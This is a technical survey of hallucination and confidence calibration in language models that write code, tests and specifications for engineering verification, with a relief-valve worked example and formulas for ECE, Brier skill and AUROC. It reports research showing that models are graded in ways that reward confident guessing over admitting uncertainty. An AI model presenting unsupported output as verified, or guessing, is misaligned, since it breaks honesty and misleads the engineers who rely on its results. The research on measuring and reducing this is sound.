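# Calibrated Uncertainty and Hallucination Mitigation in Language Models Used for Engineering Verification

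## What language models do in engineering verification, and how they err

Engineering verification is the work of showing that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. If a pump controller's specification gives the wrong pressure limit, the controller can pass every verification step, and only validation would catch the mistake. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes up 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip. Engineers now use large language models for parts of this work. The models write programs as well as the tests, rules and analyses meant to show that the programs are safe.

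A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often. The same request can therefore produce different programs on different runs. This procedure doesn't compare the finished program with the requirement, so a separate check is needed.

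### Five kinds of output and their checkers

For code, Zheng and colleagues describe AutoChip, a system in which a model writes hardware code, a compiler and a simulator run it, and the model uses the error messages to revise it. In software, the usual checker is a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the results the program should give. A pass is evidence that the program works on those inputs but doesn't establish whether it works on others.

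Models also write the tests. AutoBench generates testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a chip design and compare its responses with expected results. A simulator shows whether a testbench runs, and coverage tools measure how much of the design it exercises, though no single coverage figure establishes that the testing is complete. An engineer must judge whether the expected results are correct.

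Hardware assertions are short rules included with a design, for instance that every request must get an acknowledgement within four clock cycles. In nl2sva, an early system for translating English into assertions, the language model splits its translation into pieces that a person can edit. A model checker, which searches the states a design can reach for one that breaks the rule, then provides feedback, and a person reviews the outcome. AssertLLM works from the specification document, before there is a design to check the assertions against.

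A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a mathematical language that a program can check. A language model might translate "the pump shall never run while the inlet valve is closed" into `always (pump_on implies inlet_open)`. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code satisfies such a formula. It often passes the hard part to a solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true and reports either the values or that none exist. The proof shows only that the code satisfies the formula, so a person usually has to judge whether the formula matches the English sentence.

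Hazard analyses are the hardest to check automatically. For the same pump, a model might produce a row in which the position sensor reports the inlet valve open when it is closed, the pump runs dry and the seal fails, and the recommended fix is to add a flow sensor. No tool can execute that row, so engineers who know the plant review it, typically together and line by line.

Even where tools can check a model's output, their acceptance is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Zheng and colleagues warn that assertions, tests, repairs and proofs may all pass the available checks without capturing what the designers intended.

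### The relief valve

Consider a requirement for a pressurised tank: "The relief valve shall be open when tank pressure has been above 8 bar for 200 ms." It has two readings. The 200 ms may have to run without interruption, or it may be a total, added up over the last second. Suppose that the engineer who wrote it meant the total, because a piston pump feeds the tank and the pressure pulses. A model that receives only the sentence could plausibly return this function in the language C, for a controller that calls it every 10 ms:

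```c
/* Opens the relief valve when tank pressure has been
   above 8 bar for 200 ms. Call every 10 ms. */
static int ticks_above = 0;

void relief_valve_step(float pressure_bar) {
    if (pressure_bar > 8.0f) {
        if (ticks_above < 20) ticks_above++;
    } else {
        ticks_above = 0;
    }
    set_relief_valve(ticks_above >= 20);
}
```

The function counts successive readings above 8 bar, treats each as 10 ms, and opens the valve when the count reaches 20, or 200 ms. A single reading at or below 8 bar resets the count to zero, so the program follows the interpretation that the 200 ms must be uninterrupted. If the pressure repeatedly stays above 8 bar for 150 ms and then drops below it for 50 ms, the count reaches 15 and returns to zero in each cycle. The valve never opens, although the pressure is above the limit for 750 ms of every second. Under the intended interpretation, the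 valve should have opened 250 ms after the pressure first rose above 8 bar.

The code compiles and passes any test that holds the pressure at 9 bar for 300 ms and checks that the valve is open. If the same model writes a test that includes an interruption, the expected result will probably be a closed valve, and the function will pass that test too. A verifier could even prove the function correct against a formula based on the same reading. Checking the program against the sentence cannot expose the fault, because the program is consistent with the sentence. Someone has to ask the engineer what the sentence was meant to say, which is part of validation.

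### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination here means output that is presented as correct but that the requirement, the code or the facts do not support. The wider literature mostly defines it as plausible but nonfactual content. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. In verification, an assertion with a limit of 10 bar is an intrinsic hallucination if the requirement gives 8, and a call to a library function that does not exist is an extrinsic one.

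Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a hallucination as a confident error, one delivered without appropriate qualification. A bug, by contrast, is a defect in a program regardless of what anyone claimed about it. If the valve function opened at a count of 2 instead of 20, that would be a bug whoever wrote it, and also a hallucination if a model wrote it under a comment that gives the delay as 200 ms. If the model had added "this assumes a call every 100 ms; please check", it would only be a bug. Generated code often has no such note, so many of its bugs are hallucinations under this definition. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects such a broad usage and reserves the word for particular kinds of error. The broad usage seems more practical for verification, since a failed test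 looks the same whatever caused it.

A reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement falls outside the definition of hallucination. The relief-valve function is wrong for the tank, but the requirement's wording supports it, so even a perfect hallucination detector would let it through. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) excludes similar cases from its definition of error. If a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about cellphones, the definition does not cover the mistake because it cannot be identified from the prompt and response alone.

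Omissions also fall outside it. A hazard list that leaves out a stuck valve contains no unsupported statement, unless it also includes a claim that it is complete.

As a borderline case for the definition, suppose the model had written the same function with one more comment: "Per the requirement, any dip below 8 bar restarts the 200 ms." The code would not be a hallucination, because it is still a reasonable reading of the requirement, but the comment would be, because it attributes to the requirement a rule that isn't there. The distinction matters because a reviewer who believes the comment has no reason to look for a second reading, whereas the code alone would have left that question open.

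### How training and grading produce hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave what is probably the most discussed explanation of why models hallucinate, and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their argument covers both pretraining, when a model learns to reproduce the statistics of a huge body of text, and the tests developers then use to choose between models.

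Assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now imagine a sorting quiz in which half of the items come from the training text and half come at random from E. Any language model can take this quiz: it labels a string valid if its own probability for the string exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The theorem ties the quiz to the model's writing:

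err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_quiz is the share of quiz items that the model misclassifies. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model assigns to strings above the threshold and the total probability of those strings in the training text. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

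The inequality follows from the two ways a model can fail the quiz. If the model accepts an erroneous string, it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|. The string's share of the quiz is only 1/(2|E|), so the model writes the error more than twice as often as the quiz presents it. If the model rejects valid strings, the training text places some probability on strings below the threshold, and a model with small δ places about the same amount there. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must be on errors.

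So a model makes errors in its writing where it cannot tell correct text from incorrect text. It learns spelling and grammar easily because they follow patterns that recur everywhere, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One would expect generated code to have good syntax but contain errors in details such as a register address that appears in a single data sheet, although this is an extrapolation because their experiments used factual questions and no code. Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", plausibly because it processes tokens rather than letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly.

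Later training could remove many of these errors by teaching a model to answer "I don't know". The second half of the argument is that this has happened less than one might expect because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model writes a patch for a real software problem and unit tests decide whether it works. A model that admits it could not determine the cause gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch.

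The results of two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, illustrate the effect. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2.

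As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. With a threshold t, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). An answer that is right with probability p therefore has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, along with a precaution in which each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two answers disagreed. The precaution lowered every model's score on plain accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36) but raised every score with a stated penalty of 1 (Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26).

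### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is avoidable by describing a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Some researchers hold that hallucination is inevitable, and that no change in grading can therefore help. Cossio sets out a proof by Xu and colleagues that, for any list of computable language models, one can construct a truth function that differs from each model's output somewhere, so every model on the list is wrong about something. This is compatible with the program Kalai and colleagues describe, because Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per input and so count "I don't know" as a hallucination too. The proof also gives no error rate for the inputs that an engineer cares about.

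Yona and colleagues point out that a model can only withhold its wrong answers if it can tell them from its right ones, and they conjecture that models lack the information to do this well. In their simulation, using a confidence score about as good as published ones, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Better incentives would not change that figure. They would rather have models give the answer and express their doubt. This suits conversation better than verification, because a program runs the same way however much its author doubted it, so the doubt has to be recorded separately in a comment or a score.

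Some evidence also suggests that models do not follow a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models still answered when the stated penalties made abstention the better choice. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering. These results may reflect that developers had not trained the models under such scoring. When Moon tried a version of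 that training on one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did not follow new thresholds consistently. This is thin evidence about how frontier models would respond to such training, so the question seems open.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the incentive to guess will still matter as models become more capable, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. For example, no model, however capable, can tell from the relief-valve sentence which 200 ms the engineer meant, so the useful response is to ask. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for asking, so a model that asks scores below one that picks a reading and happens to match the tests.

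## Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an output and should track how likely the output is to be correct. Checking this requires a set of outputs whose correctness is already known. Each output's correctness label is the verdict on it from a test suite, a proof or an expert. The base rate is the share of outputs that are correct.

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are correct. Discrimination measures how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, whatever their scale. A team reviewing a batch of generated code needs calibration to estimate how many faults remain, and discrimination to choose which third to review if it doesn't have time for the rest.

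### The measures and a worked example

Let p_i be the score of output i, between 0 and 1, and let y_i be its label, 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not. Perfect calibration means that, for every value c the score can take,

P(y = 1 | p = c) = c

No finite sample can test this at every value, because few outputs have exactly the same score. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the outputs into bins by score, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gaps:

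ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of outputs, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct and conf_b their average score. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Zero is perfect for both. How good a given Brier score is depends on the base rate r, since anyone who knows r and states it every time gets r(1 − r). The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that:

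Skill = 1 − Brier / (r(1 − r))

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than stating the base rate, and a negative value is worse.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the acceptance threshold falls. The area equals the chance that a random correct output, with score p⁺, scores above a random incorrect one, with score p⁻, where a tie counts as half:

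AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

Suppose a model has written 1,000 functions, of which 700 are correct. Score A is 0.70 for every function. Score B is 0.99 for every correct function and 0.95 for every wrong one.

| | Score A | Score B | Score B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.271 | 0 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | −0.29 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

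All the functions fall into one bin under each score. For A, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero. For B, the average score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.978, so ECE is 0.978 − 0.70 = 0.278. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21 for A and 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.271 for B.

Suppose reviewers have time to check 300 functions. Score A doesn't help them choose which ones, and a random choice would find about 90 of the 300 faulty functions. With score B, they can check the 300 functions that scored 0.95 and find every fault. But anyone who read B as a probability would expect only 22 faults in the whole batch. Replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0 would make B perfect on every measure, whereas no remapping of A's scores would help reviewers find the faults.

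The Brier score mixes the two properties, and for a score with a limited number of distinct values one can separate them exactly:

Brier = Σ_c w_c (c − acc_c)² − Σ_c w_c (acc_c − r)² + r(1 − r)

Here w_c is the share of outputs with score c, and acc_c is the share of those that are correct. The added sum measures miscalibration, and the subtracted sum measures how well the score separates outputs of different accuracy. Both are zero for A. For B, miscalibration is 0.271 and separation is 0.21, the maximum for a base rate of 0.7. Ideal rescaling removes the miscalibration and leaves the separation unchanged, so the remaining skill is a fair measure of how much information the score contained.

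ECE is the easiest of these measures to misread. It depends on the number of bins. With fifty bins instead of ten, the ECE of score B is 0.292. ECE can also be low when the confidence scores are not useful. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) took 20 programs from a model for each of 100 Python tasks, computed the share that passed the security checks, and used that share as the confidence in each of the 20. ECE was 0.00 for all three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next), but they had calculated the confidence from the same verdicts it was supposed to predict. As they point out, it also cannot separate the programs that pass from those that fail within a task.

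AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports AUROC and another ranking measure but neither ECE nor Brier scores, because its confidence scores are normalised ranks with no absolute meaning. A team can use such scores to decide which outputs to review first, but not how many it needs to review.

### Rescaling a score

Rescaling means using outputs with known labels to learn a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. In Platt scaling, that function is an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

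p′ = σ(a·s + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s is the raw score, its logarithm or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), depending on the implementation. Logistic regression chooses a and b to fit the labels. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, which makes it Platt scaling without b. It is similar to the temperature setting used in sampling, but it changes only the reported confidence, not the output. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away.

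Temperature scaling has no b, which can matter a great deal. The two values of score B, 0.99 and 0.95, are 4.60 and 2.94 in log-odds. Dividing them by a positive T leaves them positive, so the 300 wrong functions will always have a score above 0.5. Platt scaling with a = 10 and b = −37.7 turns 0.99 into 0.9997 and 0.95 into 0.0003.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) defines it as finding the values closest to the labels, in squared error, that never decrease as the raw score rises. The usual algorithm goes through the outputs in order of score and averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. For example, if five functions have scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the labels at 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any later function that scores 0.9 would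 then be given a probability of 1 of being correct, based on only five functions. Because of this tendency to overfit, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, preferred Platt scaling for their study of code repair, where labelled data is scarce.

A strictly increasing rescaling h cannot improve a ranking. Because h(p⁺) is greater than h(p⁻) exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, the chance that a correct output outscores an incorrect one stays the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if a is positive. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof and recommends replacing a score that discriminates poorly, because no later adjustment can restore the missing information. If a score already ranks outputs in the order of their true probabilities, however, isotonic regression recovers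 those probabilities, according to *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012).

Isotonic regression is a partial exception to the rule because it creates ties. In the example of five functions, there are six ways to pair a correct function with an incorrect one. The raw scores order five of these pairs correctly, so AUROC is 0.83. Pooling ties the sixth pair, which then counts as half and raises AUROC to 0.92. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that, in general, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one. The theorem applies to the data used for fitting, so the improvement may not carry over to new outputs.

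### Calibration measured on generated code

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024), a preprint presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025, framed the question for code. Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B, all long superseded. The models wrote whole functions from descriptions (164 problems from HumanEval and 880 from MBPP), completed single lines in 1,988 functions from real Python projects (DyPyBench), and repaired one-line bugs (120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J). The main correctness label was passing all the tests. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so the label there was an exact match with the original fix. For line completion and Defects4J, they used both test-passing and exact-match labels.

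Some confidence scores came from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, and others came from asking the model to judge its output. Without rescaling, few of these scores were useful as probabilities. When GPT-3.5 completed a line with an average token probability above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time. For scores based on token probabilities, ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. The best raw skill score in the main experiments was about 0.05, on a set of only 120 bugs.

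Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but it mostly didn't solve the problem. If a score has little to do with correctness, logistic regression sets the slope *a* near zero, and every output receives roughly the base rate. The outputs then all fall into one bin, and the ECE is near zero, as with score A. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", and many of their rescaled scores had almost no skill. They therefore advise reporting skill alongside ECE, and they left out the ECE of any rescaled score with a skill below 0.05.

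Their best skill score for line completion, with passing the tests as the label, was 0.15. They got it by showing GPT-3.5 five similar completions with known outcomes, asking whether the new completion was correct, and rescaling the answer. For comparison, they note that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions. By those standards 0.15 is respectable, but it is still only a 15% reduction in squared error compared with always stating the base rate. I would not infer much about current models from these figures, but they confirm that ECE and AUROC do not always improve together in practice.

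When GPT-3.5 judged its own HumanEval functions true or false, rescaling reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.11 but left AUROC at 0.73.

Rescaling also needs labelled outputs from the kind of task it will be applied to. In resampling experiments, rescaling sometimes needed more than 64 labelled outputs to reach positive skill, and results kept improving into the hundreds. A curve fitted on one set of function-writing problems worked nearly as well on the other, with skill falling from 0.14 to 0.12. But when Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve for total probability on line completion and applied it to function writing, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Total probability is the product of all the token probabilities, so it is normally much lower for a function than for a line. The base rates also differ (GPT-3.5 passed 33% of line completions and 72% of MBPP problems).

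This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the tasks used to test a score and the tasks it is later used for. Siddiq and colleagues found a similar problem in somewhat newer models' stated confidence that their code was secure. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, ECE was 0.16 on self-contained Python tasks and 0.72 on patches to real repositories.

### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated over all of a project's code and badly wrong for the part that matters most. Suppose 1,000 generated functions all score 0.90 and 900 of them are correct, so ECE is zero. Of the 1,000, 900 handle logging and displays, and 855 of those (95%) are correct. The other 100 implement safety interlocks, which stop a machine from entering a dangerous state, and only 45 of those are correct. A reviewer who trusts the score expects 10 faulty interlocks, but there are 55.

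Multicalibration is the requirement that a score be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap:

P(y = 1 | p = c, output in group g) = c, for every c and every g

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to address fairness between groups of people. In the example, it would require a score of 0.95 for the ordinary functions and 0.45 for the interlocks. That change also raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75. No single increasing transformation of the raw score could do this, because it would give functions with the same raw score the same value.

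In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (December 2025), Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges applied multicalibration to code. They used three open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen-32B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote ten solutions to every problem in three benchmarks. MultiPL-E has simple problems in 18 programming languages, McEval covers 40 languages, and LiveCodeBench has harder Python problems from programming competitions. This produced 171,420 solutions, which they labelled correct if they passed all the unit tests. The raw score was the average token probability over the whole output, including the model's reasoning. They based the groups on programming language, code length and complexity.

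Their main multicalibration method finds the combination of group and score range where the average score is furthest from the accuracy, giving more weight to combinations with more outputs. It fits a correction like Platt scaling to those outputs alone, then repeats the search until the Brier score on separate validation data stops improving. A simpler method uses linear regression to add a constant to the score for each group. This corrects the group's average score, but particular score levels within the group may still be miscalibrated.

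Averaged over the paper's eight combinations of model and benchmark, skill was −0.73 for the raw score, 0.15 after Platt scaling, 0.35 with the iterative method and 0.36 with the simpler one. The gain over Platt scaling is about 0.20, less than the 0.37 in the paper's abstract. Not every variant that used groups improved on Platt scaling. One based on logistic regression did no better on average, and one based on histograms did much worse.

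The largest gain, from 0.19 to 0.76 for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably overstates the benefit. That model mostly failed by producing no code at all, which an engineer can see without a confidence score. The result for Qwen3-Coder on the same benchmark is more persuasive because the iterative method still reached a skill of 0.42 after Campos and colleagues excluded outputs without code, compared with 0.28 for the best ordinary method they tried there.

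Their results for Qwen3-Coder on McEval include a real case of the interlock problem. For each group, they averaged the squared gap between score and accuracy over the bins. After Platt scaling, this average was 0.005 for low-complexity code but 0.250 for Rust, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.5. The iterative method reduced the Rust figure to 0.036 but did not improve the Lua figure (0.033 against 0.031). McEval has only about 43 problems per language on average, so the figures for single languages are rough.

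The formal definition of approximate multicalibration allows larger errors in smaller groups, which is awkward for safety work. Campos and colleagues count a score as approximately multicalibrated if the average squared gap in each group is below the tolerance, α, divided by the group's share of all outputs. Their histogram method used a tolerance of 0.05, so the limit for a group that makes up a tenth of the outputs is 0.5. The interlocks have a squared gap of 0.45², or about 0.20, so they would pass. For any group below 5% of the outputs, the limit is above 1 and no score could fail it. It seems safer to report the error for each critical group directly.

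Someone also has to define the groups and label enough outputs in each. A program can identify the language or length of a function, but deciding whether a function is safety-relevant may take a hazard analysis. Lin and colleagues avoid naming groups by automatically clustering similar inputs and outputs. They then fit a separate Platt curve to each cluster. This improved calibration mainly for changes that responded to reviewers' comments, and less for repairs of bugs and vulnerabilities. The clusters also won't necessarily reflect how severe a failure would be.

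### Dependence on the correctness label

Every figure above depends on how correctness is labelled, and a different label can give a very different result. When Spiess and colleagues rescaled the total probability of GPT-3.5's line completions, its skill was 0.38 at predicting an exact match with the original line but only 0.07 at predicting whether the line would pass its tests. This makes sense, because a token probability estimates which text comes next, and an exact match depends only on the text. The two labels often disagreed. About half of the completions that passed the tests did not match the original, and 6.9% of those that matched failed because some tests gave different results from run to run.

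The base rate can vary even more depending on what counts as a correct repair. Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B, one of their 14 open models, repair security flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its repair was identical to the developer's in 9.7% of cases, brought the code closer to the developer's version in 31.2%, and passed a static analysis tool's checks in 72.9%. A score that averages 0.73 could be perfectly calibrated for passing those checks but would be, on average, more than seven times too high for matching the developer's fix exactly.

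Code is most often labeled correct if it passes its tests, but recent audits suggest that this label accepts too many wrong solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined patches by 30 leading coding agents for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench. They added tests for code that the original tests had not reached, then had a language model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In one problem, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

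*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure with a different method. The researchers wrote a formal specification for each of the same 500 problems and looked for inputs on which a patch would violate it. They found such inputs for about a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test.

A score calibrated to weak tests reproduces their errors. If 20% of passing patches are wrong at every level of the score, a score of 0.90 means a 72% chance that the patch is correct. The actual share of passing patches that are wrong may well vary with the score, so it is safer for experts to check a random sample of passing outputs at several score levels. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its scores, which are computed from a model's internal state and trained to predict correctness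 as measured by a benchmark.

Stricter labels err in the other direction, by rejecting correct programs. An exact match rejects any correct program that is written differently from the reference, and stronger tests can also reject correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before the main evaluation and found that, for 53 of the 500 problems, some tests depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but the number of rejected patches still depends on the judgements built into the remaining tests.

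More data does not correct a bad label. If a team tests relief-valve code against the wrong reading of the 200 ms, a score perfectly calibrated to those tests would be close to 1 for functions like the faulty one. Labelling another ten thousand functions the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the chance of passing the wrong tests. A proof based on the same reading would be no better as a label.

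## Confidence from token probabilities and internal states

The confidence score that requires the least computation comes from the model's token probabilities, which it has already computed by the time it finishes the program. At each token the model also computes thousands of internal numbers, called hidden states, and researchers have trained small classifiers to detect signs of error in them. Anyone can use both methods with an open model, but some commercial services withhold token probabilities, and normally only the developer of a closed model can access its hidden states.

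### Three summaries of token probability

Suppose a program has n tokens, and let p_t be the probability the model gave to token t, given the request and all the tokens before it. The mean token probability is

mean = (1/n) × Σ_t p_t

Sequence likelihood is the total probability that Spiess and colleagues used:

L = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Token entropy also takes in the tokens that the model could have written at that position but didn't. If p_t(v) is the probability of candidate v,

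H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) × ln p_t(v)

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. A program's entropy score is usually the average over its tokens.

If each token in a 100-token program has a probability of 0.99, the mean is 0.99 and the sequence likelihood is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Lowering one token's probability to 0.6 reduces the mean only to 0.986, though that token may be the comparison that decides whether the program works. Sequence likelihood falls further, to 0.22, but it also falls with length, so a 150-token program with every token at 0.99 has the same likelihood. Some researchers therefore average only the least confident tenth of the tokens, which here falls from 0.99 to 0.951, or take the minimum, which falls to 0.6.

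Entropy can also mislead, because it can be higher when the choice of token matters less. If the other 0.4 belongs to a single alternative, such as `>=` in place of `>`, the entropy at that token is 0.67. If it is split equally among 40 possible variable names, the entropy is 2.15, although the choice of name has no effect on what the program does.

These scores are attractive because they need only one pass through the model and no tests, and they are available before anyone runs the code. They sometimes help identify correct code. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ranked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions to 378 short Python problems by mean token probability. In the top quarter, 80% of solutions passed their tests, compared with 66% of the whole set.

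### Why probable text can be a wrong program

Correctness depends on what the program does, and a tiny difference in text can change that. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, give the example of a GPT-4o function for rotating the digits of a number, whose only fault is one `>=`. Large differences in text can also leave the behaviour unchanged, so low token probabilities on names and comments reduce the confidence score even though those choices don't affect whether the code is correct.

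Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, so a wrong choice early on can make later wrong tokens more probable. In the relief-valve function, once the code counts successive readings, resetting the count to zero is the obvious next step and probably gets a high probability. Any uncertainty about which 200 ms the engineer meant would have to appear earlier, in the tokens that set the design. Rathnasuriya and Yang show a similar case from CodeLlama. The task required comparing every pair of elements in a list, and a program that compared only neighbours had about the same mean token probability as a correct one.

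Training alone doesn't make the probability a model assigns to an answer match how often such answers are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither next-token training nor later tuning on people's preferences requires this match.

### Overconfident failures in four code models

An overconfident failure is an incorrect output that receives a high confidence score. Rathnasuriya and Yang looked for these failures in CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that are far behind the best current ones. The models solved problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with stronger tests. They also solved problems from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 software libraries. Pass rates ranged from 34% to 78% on HumanEval+ but only 6.5% to 24% on BigCodeBench.

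The study computed 17 scores from the generated programs. Some summarise token probabilities, some compare up to ten samples, and two use a language model's judgement of the result. Another six scores use only the prompt. The study measured AUROC for each model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but left out BigCodeBench because too few programs passed. Across these eight model-benchmark pairs, the best of the 17 scores reached between 0.598 and 0.696. This range is optimistic because the best score was chosen after seeing the results, and which score was best varied between pairs. Perplexity, a length-adjusted form of sequence likelihood, was among the best for CodeLlama on HumanEval+ (0.670) but close to guessing for OpenCoder on MBPP+ (0.517).

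The six scores from the prompt were mostly weaker, between 0.52 and 0.62. The exception was the entropy of the first prediction after the prompt, which reached 0.70 for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, higher than any of the 17 scores that used the program.

The rankings were weak because the models wrote nearly everything with high confidence. On HumanEval+, correct and incorrect programs differed in mean token probability by at most 0.012. On BigCodeBench, two models had higher averages on their failures than on their successes. CodeLlama averaged 0.956 on failures and 0.943 on successes, and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 0.920 and 0.897. Averaging only the least confident tenth of the tokens didn't help, since CodeLlama still averaged 0.730 on failures and 0.602 on successes.

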